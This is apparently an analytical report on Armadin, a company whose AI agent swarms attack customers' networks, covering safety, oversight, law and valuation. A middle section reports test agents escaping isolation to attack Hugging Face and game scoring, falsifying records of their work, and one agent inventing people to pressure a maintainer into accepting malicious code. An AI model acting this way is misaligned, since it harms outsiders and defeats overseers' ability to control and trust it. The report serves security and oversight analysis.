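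A stronger objection is that defenders can use the same models with better information. Cisco Talos, another security vendor, recommends in *It's not personal, it's just business* that defenders build agents to find and fix their own weaknesses first. Fleischer's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* (2026) argues that AI doesn't inherently favour attackers, because defenders already know how their own systems are laid out. A company can let its agents search for months without hiding, and can give them the source code, network plans and administrator's login that an attacker's agents usually start without.

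The advantage is smaller in practice. Many large organisations don't have a complete map. Most companies also run software that other people wrote, which they can search for flaws but can't repair until the maker releases a patch.

Faster attacks make slow patching more dangerous. Suppose a company takes 20 days to install a patch and attackers need 14 days to build an exploit from it. The company is exposed for 6 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the exposure rises to 19 days, more than three times as long. But if AI also helps the company test and install patches within a day, the exposure disappears. Whether attackers or defenders gain depends more on whether patching can speed up as much as attacks have than on who has the better model. This is why Hultquist thinks patching by hand is no longer viable.

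Hultquist is more hopeful about new software. He expects it to be the most secure code ever shipped, because developers will be able to check it with the best models before release. But AI is now finding many vulnerabilities in old code that everybody already depends on and that people thought was sound. Defenders have to fix these faster than attackers can exploit them, so he expects a dangerous period followed by a safer one.

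Mandia's "for now" is compatible with this. The autumn's cases suggest that the dangerous period has begun, but they can't show how long it will last. Stamos fears that much of the world's basic software may be beyond repair, because developers wrote it in languages that make certain memory errors easy. If so, the industry would have to rebuild it rather than patch it, and in March he said nobody was doing so.

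## Can an autonomous attacker be run safely on a live network?

Armadin's agents attack the systems a customer's business runs on, so they can do some of the same damage as real intruders. A test copy would be safer to attack, but it rarely has the same security settings and traffic as the original. Katav (2026), in *Is DDoS Testing Safe to Run Against Production?*, therefore recommends testing live systems when the customer is ready. Katav writes about tests that flood a website with traffic, but the article's conditions suit most simulated attacks: the customer should authorise the test, limit its scope, watch it and be able to stop it at any moment. Katav warns that some risk remains even then.

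### What can go wrong

The simplest accident is an outage. If Armadin's agents attacked the imaginary hospital group described earlier, an old laboratory computer might crash when it received a request its makers never expected. If the agents guessed passwords, the login system might lock nurses out of their accounts. Both accidents can happen without a successful break-in. During the TENEX.ai test, the average service received about one action every six minutes, which is a light load, but attacks come in bursts and some machines are fragile.

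Defensive tools can fail too. After the FBI warned about ARTEX in November, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cautioned that logging systems can slow down or fail when many agents attack at once, according to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. The Alliance was referring to criminals, but an authorised swarm also generates a great deal of activity. If a test overloaded the hospital's logs, a real intruder could go unnoticed.

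A successful attack creates other problems. An agent that opens patient records to prove it can reach them exposes them, and copies may remain in Armadin's logs. Any account it creates or setting it changes could give the next intruder a way in. The external tests that Armadin (2026) sells through Palo Alto Networks only simulate what follows a break-in. This should reduce the risk to data, though how much depends on how realistic the simulation is.

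The agents may also reach somebody else's computers. The hospital's booking site might run on a hosting company's machines and take payments through a bank. An agent that uses a stolen password to move from one system to the next may enter either company's network without any obvious sign that it has left the hospital's.

### How human testers stay within the law

Human testers agree on the limits in writing before they start. The contract normally lists the systems they may attack, the dates, and whom to call if something breaks. Separate rules of engagement set out which methods they may use. Microsoft's *Rules of Engagement*, an example from its guidance for software teams, allows heavy scanning but forbids deliberately crashing services or tricking staff into giving up their passwords.

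In the United States, permission separates a penetration test from a crime. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. The law covers practically every machine connected to the internet, and some victims can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. A tester with permission to attack a web server therefore needs the contract to cover the database behind it too.

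Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions. It is also unclear how the law treats a company whose agent attacks a stranger's computer against instructions, because the main offences require intent and the company may not have intended the attack.

The customer's permission may not be enough either. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* allows Amazon's cloud customers to test their own applications with floods of traffic, but only on Amazon's terms, which include using one of its partner companies. A hospital that uses AWS can't waive those terms.

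Writing the same limits into an AI agent is awkward, because its job is to do things that developers usually train models to refuse. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* calls this the authorisation paradox. An ordinary safety filter tries to prevent all harm, but a testing agent needs to do the harm its customer has agreed to and no more.

### Armadin's safeguards

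Armadin and its investor Kleiner Perkins describe three safeguards. Armadin (2026) says in its announcement of the TENEX.ai test that every action passed through a control layer and that a safety model trained on expert feedback supervised the swarm. Kleiner Perkins adds that a human red team oversees the system. Travis Lanham, Armadin's chief technology officer, presented these controls as the company's answer to the summer's accidents elsewhere. He said the industry had just seen what happens when a capable system "has nothing enforcing what it is allowed to do".

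A control layer is presumably a program that checks each of the agents' actions before it reaches the network. It could block every address outside the agreed list and limit how fast the agents send requests. Fixed rules work well for this, but it is hard to write rules that predict whether a particular command might crash a laboratory computer. The safety model, trained on experts' judgments about which actions to allow, probably handles those cases.

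Even controls that misjudged only one action in a million would have made about 17 mistakes during the 17 million actions of the TENEX.ai test. Most might do no harm, but the customer would want to know about any that did.

Armadin has not published the rules its control layer enforces, how often the safety model errs, when a person steps in, or how many actions the controls have blocked. No outside group appears to have tested the safeguards. OECD's *Armadin Raises $189.9M to Develop Autonomous AI Cyber Defense Platform*, an AI-written entry in a public database of AI risks, lists the company as a hazard with no actual incident. But the entry dates from the March launch and draws on news of the funding, so it is little evidence of safety. XBOW, a competitor, has published a whitepaper on its own safeguards and argues that the network should make forbidden targets unreachable, because an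 agent can't be trusted to enforce its own limits.

### Can a human be in charge of a swarm?

Human oversight seems to conflict with what Kevin Mandia said at the March launch. According to Armadin's announcement, he thinks defenders will lose if they keep "a human in the loop for every defense decision", meaning that a person must approve each decision before the machine acts on it. Others in the industry agree. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud called human approval too slow for much of defence, and Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said it was not a long-term solution for large operations, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026).

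Strictly, there is no contradiction, because Mandia was talking about the defenders' decisions, while the red team oversees Armadin's attackers. Overseeing a system also doesn't mean approving everything it does. But his reasoning about speed also applies to the red team. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each action in the TENEX.ai test, Armadin would have needed about 660 people working without a break for three days. The red team can therefore set limits, watch for trouble and stop the swarm, but it can't approve every action.

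A small team could approve the swarm's riskier actions. Waiting for approval only delays a test, whereas a defender who waits during a real attack may lose the network. The swarm launched 1,300 attacks in three days, or about 18 an hour, so a small team could have reviewed a short plan for each and approved every move between important systems. A hospital might prefer a test run this way, even though it would be slower and less like a real attack. Those drawbacks may be why Armadin emphasises automatic controls.

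People also stayed involved in the defence during Armadin's own demonstration. Armadin says TENEX.ai's analysts remained accountable for every decision to investigate or escalate an alert. This is looser oversight than approving each decision in advance, but it still falls short of the autonomous defence Mandia wants.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest evidence that swarms can leave their assigned task is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Many of the agents had received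 accidentally impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro argues in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that an agent told to exploit flaws doesn't inherently know where the test ends and the real internet begins. METR's findings are more troubling, as the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on their shared message board took part. A clearer description of the boundary might therefore have made little difference.

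In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent also falsified the record of its work, making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small trials, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. Still, a safety system that relied on the agents' own logs could miss what the agents actually did. Armadin's controls would need to observe the network traffic directly, from somewhere the agents can't reach.

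METR can't settle whether controls like Armadin's would have prevented the attack, because its agreement with OpenAI put the effectiveness of safeguards outside the review's scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

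David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, writes in SC Media that Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring gave the first signs of the intrusion. Hugging Face staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The outcome may show how courts will treat a company whose agents exceed their limits.

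### The UK test that reached real people

Later the same month, agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing on a simulated network acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

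How often an agent went out of bounds depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These are few runs of one unusual task, so they don't predict how often Armadin's agents would stray. But because the models differed so much, a customer should ask which ones the swarm uses and whether Armadin repeats its safety tests whenever it changes models.

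AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The activity began on 25 July. AISI had nothing designed to watch this test as it ran, so it noticed the activity only on 28 July, through its general security monitoring. It then stopped everything within about an hour. The activity had gone unnoticed for three days, as long as Armadin's whole attack on the institution that TENEX.ai defended.

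In the incident report, AISI called the evidence mixed on whether Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with real people. It could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Telling an agent the truth might improve its behavior if it has mistaken strangers for part of an exercise, but an agent that already knows they are real needs a barrier it can't cross. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued the attack.

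### How far these cases apply to Armadin

Both incidents happened in laboratories, where the aim was to measure what models could do. A commercial test shares some of the same conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI | AISI | Armadin's commercial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents got out of an environment meant to contain them | Allowed on purpose | Necessary for external attacks |
| Agents share information | Against OpenAI's intentions | Against AISI's intentions | Part of the design |
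| Task may have no permitted solution | Often, by mistake | Sometimes, by mistake | Yes, if the customer is well defended |
| Supervision during the test | Outside METR's inquiry | General monitoring only | Control layer and safety model, according to Armadin |

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some of its agents did so even when they had what they needed to succeed. A customer with excellent defences gives Armadin's agents a nearly impossible task. The right result may be "we found no way in", but an agent trained to find attack paths may keep looking, and a supplier or an employee's private account may offer an easier route. Armadin could train its agents to accept an honest failure, but it has not said whether it does.

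If one agent wrongly records a supplier's server as the customer's, every other agent that consults the shared graph may attack it. But the graph also gives the control layer a single place to correct the error, which neither OpenAI nor AISI had.

Armadin also has advantages that the laboratories lacked. Its customers have agreed to the attack and can watch it from their side. Its staff know that the targets are real, and the company has strong reason to take care because a serious accident could ruin it. Its controls would address AISI's main failings if they work as described, but that is very uncertain while nobody outside the company has tested them.

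### If somebody steals the attacker

A safe tool can still become dangerous if it is stolen, and Mandia has dealt with such a theft before. In December 2020 FireEye, which he then ran, disclosed that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools its red team used to test customers. FireEye said none of the tools exploited unknown flaws, and it published hundreds of countermeasures. A stolen copy of Armadin's platform would be harder to counter because its agents devise new attacks as they go.

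Criminals may not need to steal Armadin's software. ARTEX began as a tool for legitimate testers, and Google has confirmed that attackers used two similar free programs, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Armadin's software is therefore less valuable to them than it would have been a year ago. Its records are still worth stealing because they contain tested routes into some of the largest US companies and government bodies, and no free program can supply those.

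Someone who stole a customer's Armadin login might be able to read that customer's attack paths, or perhaps start an attack that the defenders would mistake for a test. Criminals already break into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI models, in some cases running up bills of more than $100,000 a day, according to TechRadar. Narcisi (2026) reports in *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* that Cisco's red-teaming product, which now uses Claude Mythos, allows only authorised targets, ties each test to a named operator and keeps full records. Armadin may do the same, but it has not published its arrangements.

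### What would earn a customer's trust

A customer could test some of the safeguards before running the swarm on important systems. It could put a decoy server beside the systems in scope, leave the decoy's password where the agents are likely to find it, and declare the server off limits. Any login attempt would show that the agents had ignored the boundary, and the customer could also see whether the control layer blocked the attempt. In a second test, the customer could give the agents a target with no known way in and see whether they stop. For both tests, the customer should rely on its own network records instead of Armadin's logs.

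The stop button should also be tested, because a one-minute delay would allow about 4,000 more actions at the average rate in the TENEX.ai test.

Armadin's overall safety record would help only if it is long and complete. If the company ran 100 tests without a serious accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Near misses would be more informative because they are more common. The useful figures are how many out-of-scope actions the controls blocked, and how many they missed, per million actions. METR has urged AI companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder. Armadin's customers could require the same in their contracts, including a right to see incidents that affected other customers, with the names removed.

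## Is Armadin worth $2.5 billion?

Armadin's price makes sense only as a bet that it will become one of the largest security companies, because nothing it has published about its current business supports $2.5 billion. Its October announcement doesn't disclose its revenue or number of customers. The investors who negotiated the price presumably saw both figures, but in public they have talked about Mandia, the threat from AI and the size of the opportunity.

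### Why the investors paid

David George of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) expects Armadin to become the defining security leader of the AI era. "Every major platform shift creates a new generation of security leaders," he said in the announcement, as Help Net Security reported. A platform shift is a change in the technology that most companies build on, such as the move from their own servers to the cloud.

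a16z explains this reasoning in an essay on AI and security. Attackers who use AI pay almost nothing for each extra attack, while defenders pay more for every control they add. a16z argues that adding AI features to older products can't close that gap and that new designs are needed, as they were for next-generation firewalls. The comparison is encouraging for investors because Palo Alto Networks grew from a start-up into one of the largest security companies by selling those firewalls. But it supports new designs in general, and many companies besides Armadin have one. The winners of earlier shifts also know this argument, and some are building new AI products.

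Ping Li of Accel said in October that Armadin had "set the standard" for AI-powered offensive security in less than a year, but he cited no comparison with other products. In his post on the Series A, Li wrote more about Mandia, whom he described as the person chief executives call "during their darkest hours". Kleiner Perkins gives much the same reason for investing.

Mandia's reputation is commercially valuable in this market. A security chief who lets AI agents attack a live network takes a personal risk, and can defend that decision more easily if the board has heard of the supplier's founder. Mandia joined Amazon's board in early September, according to ChannelNews' *Cybersécurité offensive*, and sits on its audit and security committees. His name should get Armadin a first meeting almost anywhere, but whether a customer renews a year later depends on what the agents found and whether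 anybody could fix it.

Both lead investors also have a history with CrowdStrike, a security company that grew from a start-up into a giant. Accel was an early backer, and *David George*, a16z's profile of its partner, lists CrowdStrike among the companies he worked on at his previous firm, General Atlantic. They know what such a success looks like, but they may also be quick to see another one, since the many start-ups with famous founders that failed are easier to forget.

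The evidence of demand is mixed. Reuters reports that investors have put large sums into young companies defending against AI attacks, but this doesn't show that customers will pay for their products. Palo Alto Networks has better access to customers. When it announced its partnership with Armadin in April, it said it had spoken to hundreds of security chiefs within a few weeks and that all of them felt the urgency. The ARTEX attacks became widely known half a year later, so the worry has probably grown since April.

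### Selling through larger companies

Armadin's April partnership with Palo Alto Networks gives it a quick way to reach buyers. Palo Alto Networks offers an "External AI Hyperattack Assessment" as an added layer of Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense, a service for finding and repairing weaknesses that AI attackers could use. Armadin's agents carry out the external attack, and Unit 42's experts use the results. Palo Alto Networks already has contracts with thousands of large organisations, so Armadin can skip much of the slow approval process for new suppliers.

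CrowdStrike gives Armadin a second route to customers. Besides the partnership for internal tests, Armadin joined Project QuiltWorks, a coalition that CrowdStrike set up to find and fix weaknesses with frontier models. KPMG, Infosys, Wipro and other large consulting firms joined at the same time. They do a lot of the repair work that follows a test, so they have reason to recommend tests that produce a clear list of things to fix.

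None of the companies has published how many customers have bought Armadin's tests this way or how they divide the money. If a partner keeps half of each sale, Armadin needs twice as many sales to reach the same revenue. The partner also keeps the relationship with the customer. A customer that buys the assessment from Unit 42 may see it as a Palo Alto Networks product, and Palo Alto Networks could later replace Armadin's agents with its own without the customer noticing much.

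Investors pay more for companies that sell subscriptions, which renew every year, than for those that sell one-off jobs and have to win each sale again. Armadin presents its platform as continuous, but a customer could buy the Unit 42 assessment just once. Mandiant's consulting business had the same problem because it depended on a steady supply of new break-ins.

### George Kurtz on the board

Armadin appointed George Kurtz, the founder and chief executive of CrowdStrike, as an independent director on 27 April 2026 (Armadin, 2026). Kurtz and Mandia worked together about 25 years ago at Foundstone, a security firm Kurtz founded. Kurtz said he was joining because Armadin was building "something the market needs and has not had", according to CIO Influence's *CrowdStrike Founder and CEO George Kurtz Joins Board of Armadin*. Three days later, CrowdStrike and Armadin announced their partnership.

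On 1 September CrowdStrike unveiled a competing product, SafeMind, which has an attacking model called Red Tempest and a defending model called Blue Solano. SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026) explains that Red Tempest looks for attack paths in a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the customer's systems. Blue Solano closes those paths, and the two repeat the cycle until Red Tempest finds none. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, told SiliconANGLE that the company believed it could "build a better red teaming model" and would also supply the fix.

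Kurtz therefore runs one company that wants to sell automated red teaming and sits on the board of another. A director normally sees product plans, prices and customer lists, and hears about any talks to sell the company, all of which would be useful to CrowdStrike. If CrowdStrike ever wanted to buy Armadin, Kurtz would have duties to both companies.

The usual remedy is for the director to skip any board discussion that concerns the other company and receive no papers on it. This works well when the overlap is narrow, but Armadin sells little besides automated attacks, so the director could have to miss most of the board's discussions. Armadin doesn't appear to have published any rules for handling the conflict.

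US law may eventually limit the arrangement. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, generally forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small overlaps, such as when the competing sales are less than 2% of either company's total. Quartr's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) Proxy filing summary* (2026) gives CrowdStrike's revenue for its 2026 financial year as $4.81 billion, which puts its 2% threshold at about $96 million. In September, CrowdStrike had not announced a price or general release date for SafeMind, according to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity AI*, so its competing sales are probably far below that.

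Calling Kurtz "independent" is generous in any case. Nasdaq, where CrowdStrike trades, doesn't count a director who is an executive of a business partner as independent if payments between the two companies exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. The rule doesn't bind Armadin, which is private. But Kurtz would fail the test if CrowdStrike's customers pay for Armadin through CrowdStrike and those payments exceed the limit.

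On a more favourable reading, CrowdStrike could sell both products to the same customer, because Armadin attacks the real network, including the forgotten servers and stray passwords that a digital twin may leave out. Kurtz also knows better than almost anyone how to build a large security company, and CrowdStrike is an obvious buyer if Armadin wants to sell. Investors in October knew about the board seat and SafeMind and still paid the price. They may have judged that Kurtz's help was worth more than the information he might take to CrowdStrike.

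### How much revenue the price implies

Investors often compare companies by their revenue multiple, which is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue. The multiple is higher for companies that grow quickly and keep most of what they earn. The table shows the revenue Armadin would need to justify $2.5 billion at three multiples, along with a security company valued at roughly each multiple.

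| Multiple | Revenue needed | A company valued at about this multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $250 million | Mandiant, bought by Google in 2022 (11) |
| 20 | $125 million | Armis, which ServiceNow agreed to buy in December 2025 (23) |
| 40 | $62.5 million | CrowdStrike, on the stock market in mid-2026 (40) |

Mandiant reported revenue of about $483 million for 2021, the year before Google agreed to buy it for $5.4 billion. Armis had about $340 million in recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, when ServiceNow offered $7.75 billion for it. CrowdStrike's market value is $195 billion, according to the data site Boardroom Alpha's copy of the company's *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026).

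Mandiant is in some ways a closer comparison for Armadin than CrowdStrike, which Armadin's backers would prefer. Mandiant had the same chief executive and much the same reputation, yet Google paid only 11 times its revenue, largely because consulting work is expensive to provide. Part of Armadin's revenue will resemble Mandiant's if its red team has to supervise every test, but the higher multiples are fairer if the software does nearly everything.

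Armadin is also much younger than any of them, and investors pay for the revenue they expect later. If it had $20 million in annual revenue now and doubled that every year, the price would be 125 times its present revenue but only about 16 times its revenue in three years, which would be $160 million. A young company can grow that fast, whereas CrowdStrike, with billions in sales, grew by 22% in its last financial year.

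If the average customer paid $500,000 a year, Armadin would need 125 customers to reach $62.5 million in annual revenue and 500 to reach $250 million. If it charged $499 a month, as its small competitor MindFort does, it would need more than 10,000 customers to reach even $62.5 million. Armadin therefore has to persuade large organisations to pay large sums every year.

Armadin might not make a profit on a customer paying $500,000. At the price per token in AISI's latest tests, a weekly attack the size of the TENEX.ai test would cost between $1.2 million and $10.8 million a year. Armadin could avoid most of that cost by retesting only what has changed, or by using smaller models of its own. But investors who apply the usual software multiples assume that serving a customer costs little, and a company that spends most of its revenue on computing should be valued at a lower multiple.

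Venture investors can also lose money on most of their companies and still do well if one or two become enormous, so the price may depend mainly on the chance that Armadin becomes another CrowdStrike. If Armadin would then be worth $195 billion and otherwise nothing, and investors want to earn 25% a year, a chance of about 4% would justify the October price if success took five years. The chance would have to be 12% if success took ten years and 36% if it took fifteen.

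CrowdStrike has taken about fifteen years to reach its current size. An investor who thinks AI will let Armadin do the same in five can justify paying $2.5 billion even if the chance of success is small, while one who expects the usual pace needs to be unusually confident that it will succeed. These assumptions are crude. Armadin could also sell itself for a few billion dollars, which would lower the chance of success needed to justify the price, and it will probably issue more shares, which would raise it. But the assumptions show why the investors talk so much about new eras and platform shifts. At this price, they would be disappointed if Armadin became only a respectable medium-sized security company.

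### Rivals and their prices

Armadin has many competitors, and most of them have raised far less money. The table lists some that raised money in 2026 and two companies that do related work. The last column is based on the assumption that the valuations are post-money.

| Company | What it sells | Round | Valuation | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armadin | AI attacks on a customer's own systems | $255.5 million, October | over $2.5 billion | 10% |
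| Method | The same, for large companies and government | $140 million, December | $1.4 billion | 10% |
| Hadrian | AI attacks on a customer's own systems | $40 million, October | – | – |
| A | An AI attacker that links weaknesses into paths | $37 million, June | – | – |
| Aikido | Finding and repairing flaws in software | $370 million, December | $4 billion | 9% |
| Twenty | Offensive tools for cyber warfare | $100 million, June | $1 billion | 10% |

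Method, based in New York, is the most useful comparison. *Cyber bonanza* (Riley, 2026) describes its platform, which large companies and government agencies use to attack their own networks before an enemy does. Method names some of its customers, including the investment firm Blackstone and US Cyber Command, and in September the US Space Force awarded it $30 million. Method also lets customers decide which actions its agents may take and when a person has to approve them. Armadin hasn't publicly described similar controls, yet its investors valued it at nearly twice as much as Method. Mandia's reputation and Armadin's partnerships may explain the difference, or Armadin may have better results that it hasn't published.

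Hadrian, an Amsterdam company, has raised $65 million in total, according to *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform* (Townsend, 2026). Another company, called A, raised $37 million in June (Fortune, 2026). *Outgunning AI Weaponization* (2026), from its investor Lightspeed, argues, much as Armadin might, that malicious agents link vulnerabilities of every kind into real attack paths and that the old security model can't cope. XBOW and Horizon3.ai, two older specialists in automated penetration testing, raised $75 million and $100 million respectively in June 2025, and RunSybil sells similar agents.

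Armadin's $445 million thus gives it a real advantage over most of its direct rivals, because it can pay for more computing power, more experts and a larger sales force. But money matters less if a good model does most of the attacking, and investors probably wouldn't have backed the small companies if they thought Armadin had already won.

Twenty, unlike Armadin, makes tools for attacking adversaries. Its chief executive, Joseph Lin, says the company exists "to industrialize cyber warfare", according to Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026). Its natural customers are governments, so it has a much smaller market than Armadin, which can sell to any large organisation. But the two companies' work requires similar skills, so Armadin could move towards government work if demand from companies fell short, and In-Q-Tel's investment would help it do so.

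Aikido offers the best evidence on growth. Stanciuc notes that Aikido's valuation quadrupled between January and December. Aikido told investors and the press that its revenue had grown fivefold in the same period, so its valuation fell by about a fifth relative to revenue. Armadin's share price may have risen almost as fast since March, but Armadin hasn't given a sales figure to show whether its business kept up.

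The last column of the table shows that Armadin, Method, Aikido and Twenty each sold a stake of between 9% and 10%, although they do different things and differ greatly in size. Upwind, the cloud security company that raised $400 million in October, sold about 11%. If founders and investors start from the idea that a round should sell about a tenth of the company, the valuation is ten times the money raised, so a company that wants $250 million is valued at $2.5 billion. Investors must still believe the business could be worth that much, but the precise figure may reflect Armadin's spending plans as much as its value.

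### What if everyone gets the same attacker?

Frontier models have improved so quickly that they could make Armadin either far more capable or unnecessary. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt without Armadin's software. Better models improve Armadin's agents, but they also improve Method's and Hadrian's, and they let a customer's own staff do work that used to require a specialist firm.

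The AI laboratories are already selling security products. On 30 April, the day Armadin announced its two partnerships, Anthropic released a public test version of Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and writes patches, according to CrowdStrike (2026). The product competes more with Aikido than with Armadin. In the insurance company example, Claude Security might find the flaw in the old test server's code, but it would not search a shared folder for a forgotten password. Finding the password requires access to the network and permission to attack it.

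A laboratory could also offer network attacks, and it would always have the newest model first. But it would risk damaging its customers' systems, and after the summer's accidents at OpenAI and AISI many companies would hesitate to let it attack their networks. For now the laboratories seem more likely to supply models to security companies than to replace them. But a supplier can raise its prices or change its rules. The laboratories restrict hacking in their public models and give fuller access to selected organisations, including Palo Alto Networks. If Armadin depends on one of these models, it needs the laboratory to keep giving it that access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would protect it against being cut off, but they are some months behind the best.

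Large security vendors threaten Armadin more directly because they can add an AI attacker to products that customers already use. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and collects data on trillions of events a day. CrowdStrike trained SafeMind on this data and on fifteen years of its break-in investigations. When CrowdStrike opened the laboratory behind SafeMind, Kurtz spoke of the company's "data moat", as CrowdStrike (2026) reported, and said that AI talent of this quality "belongs on the platform where breaches are stopped", meaning CrowdStrike's. The remark was awkward because Kurtz is also a director of Armadin.

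SafeMind may be less impressive in practice. Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* points out that CrowdStrike's performance figures come from its own tests and that it limits who may use the models separately from Falcon. An attack on a simulated copy is also less reliable if the copy is incomplete or inaccurate. The insurer's old test server may be missing from the simulation if Falcon isn't installed on it, and Armadin's agents should do best on forgotten machines like that. Still, many security chiefs would accept a slightly worse test that includes the repairs and needs no new contract.

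Some customers will build their own attackers, as the internet services company Cloudflare has done. The software is no longer a great obstacle, since free programs such as PentAGI already combine agents with hacking tools. The cost of the models isn't one either. An attack like AISI's every day for a year would cost about $61,000, at $168 each, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The engineers would cost more. If a bank needed four to build the system, watch it and check its findings, it might spend $1.5 million a year on them, and paying Armadin $500,000 would be much cheaper. Cheaper models would hardly change this comparison, but models reliable enough to need only one engineer would. The largest companies, which are the customers Armadin wants, can most easily afford such a team.

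An outside tester has some lasting advantages. Boards and regulators often want an assessment from somebody who didn't build the defences, and a company's own engineers may avoid testing the systems their colleagues are proudest of. A supplier that attacks many networks also sees more kinds of mistakes than any one customer.

What does Armadin own that a better model wouldn't give everyone? The company said in April that it trains its AI on real attacker behaviour, and Evan Peña has described turning decades of red-team experience into models. At its March launch, Armadin also promised "a unified, scalable platform" to find exploitable risks, prove them and fix them, according to Help Net Security's *Armadin secures $189.9 million to counter AI-driven cyber threats*. Its investors also cite the knowledge graph and the ability to learn from each attempt.

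The training is the hardest of these to judge. Expert knowledge was valuable when models often failed to recognise an opening, as ARTEMIS did at the university. But each new frontier model has needed less of this help, and the next one may already have the expertise that Armadin spends a year building into its agents. Armadin also started without the records of Mandiant's investigations, which presumably went to Google when it bought Mandiant, while CrowdStrike still has the records of its own investigations.

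The knowledge graph could keep customers from leaving. After two years, Armadin's graph of a hospital group might record hundreds of old weaknesses, which repairs failed, and which laboratory computers the agents must test cautiously. A new supplier would lack that history but could rebuild the basic map quickly. The TENEX.ai test took Armadin's agents three days, and better agents at another company could presumably be as quick. As agents make networks easier to map, an existing map becomes less valuable.

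Learning across customers would be a stronger defence against rivals, if Armadin does it and its customers allow it, because a competitor with the same frontier model but fewer customers would fall behind. The safety controls might also be hard to copy, because a bank will trust them only after a long record of careful work on live networks. Armadin hasn't yet shown either publicly.

A customer could settle much of the question by giving the same frontier model to Armadin's software and to a free program, letting both attack the same network for the same cost, and counting the serious attack paths that each one proved. The customer could then repeat the test with each new model. If Armadin's lead held, the company would have a lasting advantage. If the lead shrank each time, its software would be compensating for weaknesses in the models that the AI laboratories were about to remove.

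### After the fall in AI shares

Armadin benefited from announcing the round before AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026. The fall didn't change its official value, but it affects what the company might fetch later. Investors in private companies make most of their money when a company lists on the stock market or sells itself to a larger one, and a buyer whose own shares have fallen has less to spend. Lower share prices also reduce the revenue multiples that investors use as a guide. If CrowdStrike's multiple fell from 40 to 30, Armadin would need about $83 million in revenue to justify $2.5 billion at that multiple, instead of $62.5 million.

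Investors kept funding security companies. Aikido and Method both announced rounds on 3 December, raising $510 million between them, and Riley wrote that cybersecurity "continues to rake in investment". Two large rounds don't show whether total funding slowed, since weaker companies may have failed to raise anything, and the investors may have agreed on the prices weeks earlier. Still, both companies raised money at high valuations after a bad autumn for AI shares, and Method sells nearly the same thing as Armadin.

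Security might hold up better than the rest of AI. Investors in data centres worry that companies won't find enough profitable uses for all that computing power, but a security company only needs attackers to find uses for it, and the autumn's break-ins showed that they had. A long slump would still hurt Armadin, because customers would cut their budgets, and a new kind of test is easier to postpone than the software that protects their computers.

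Armadin doesn't need to test its valuation in the market soon. Even if it spent $100 million a year more than it earned, the October funding alone would last until the spring of 2029.
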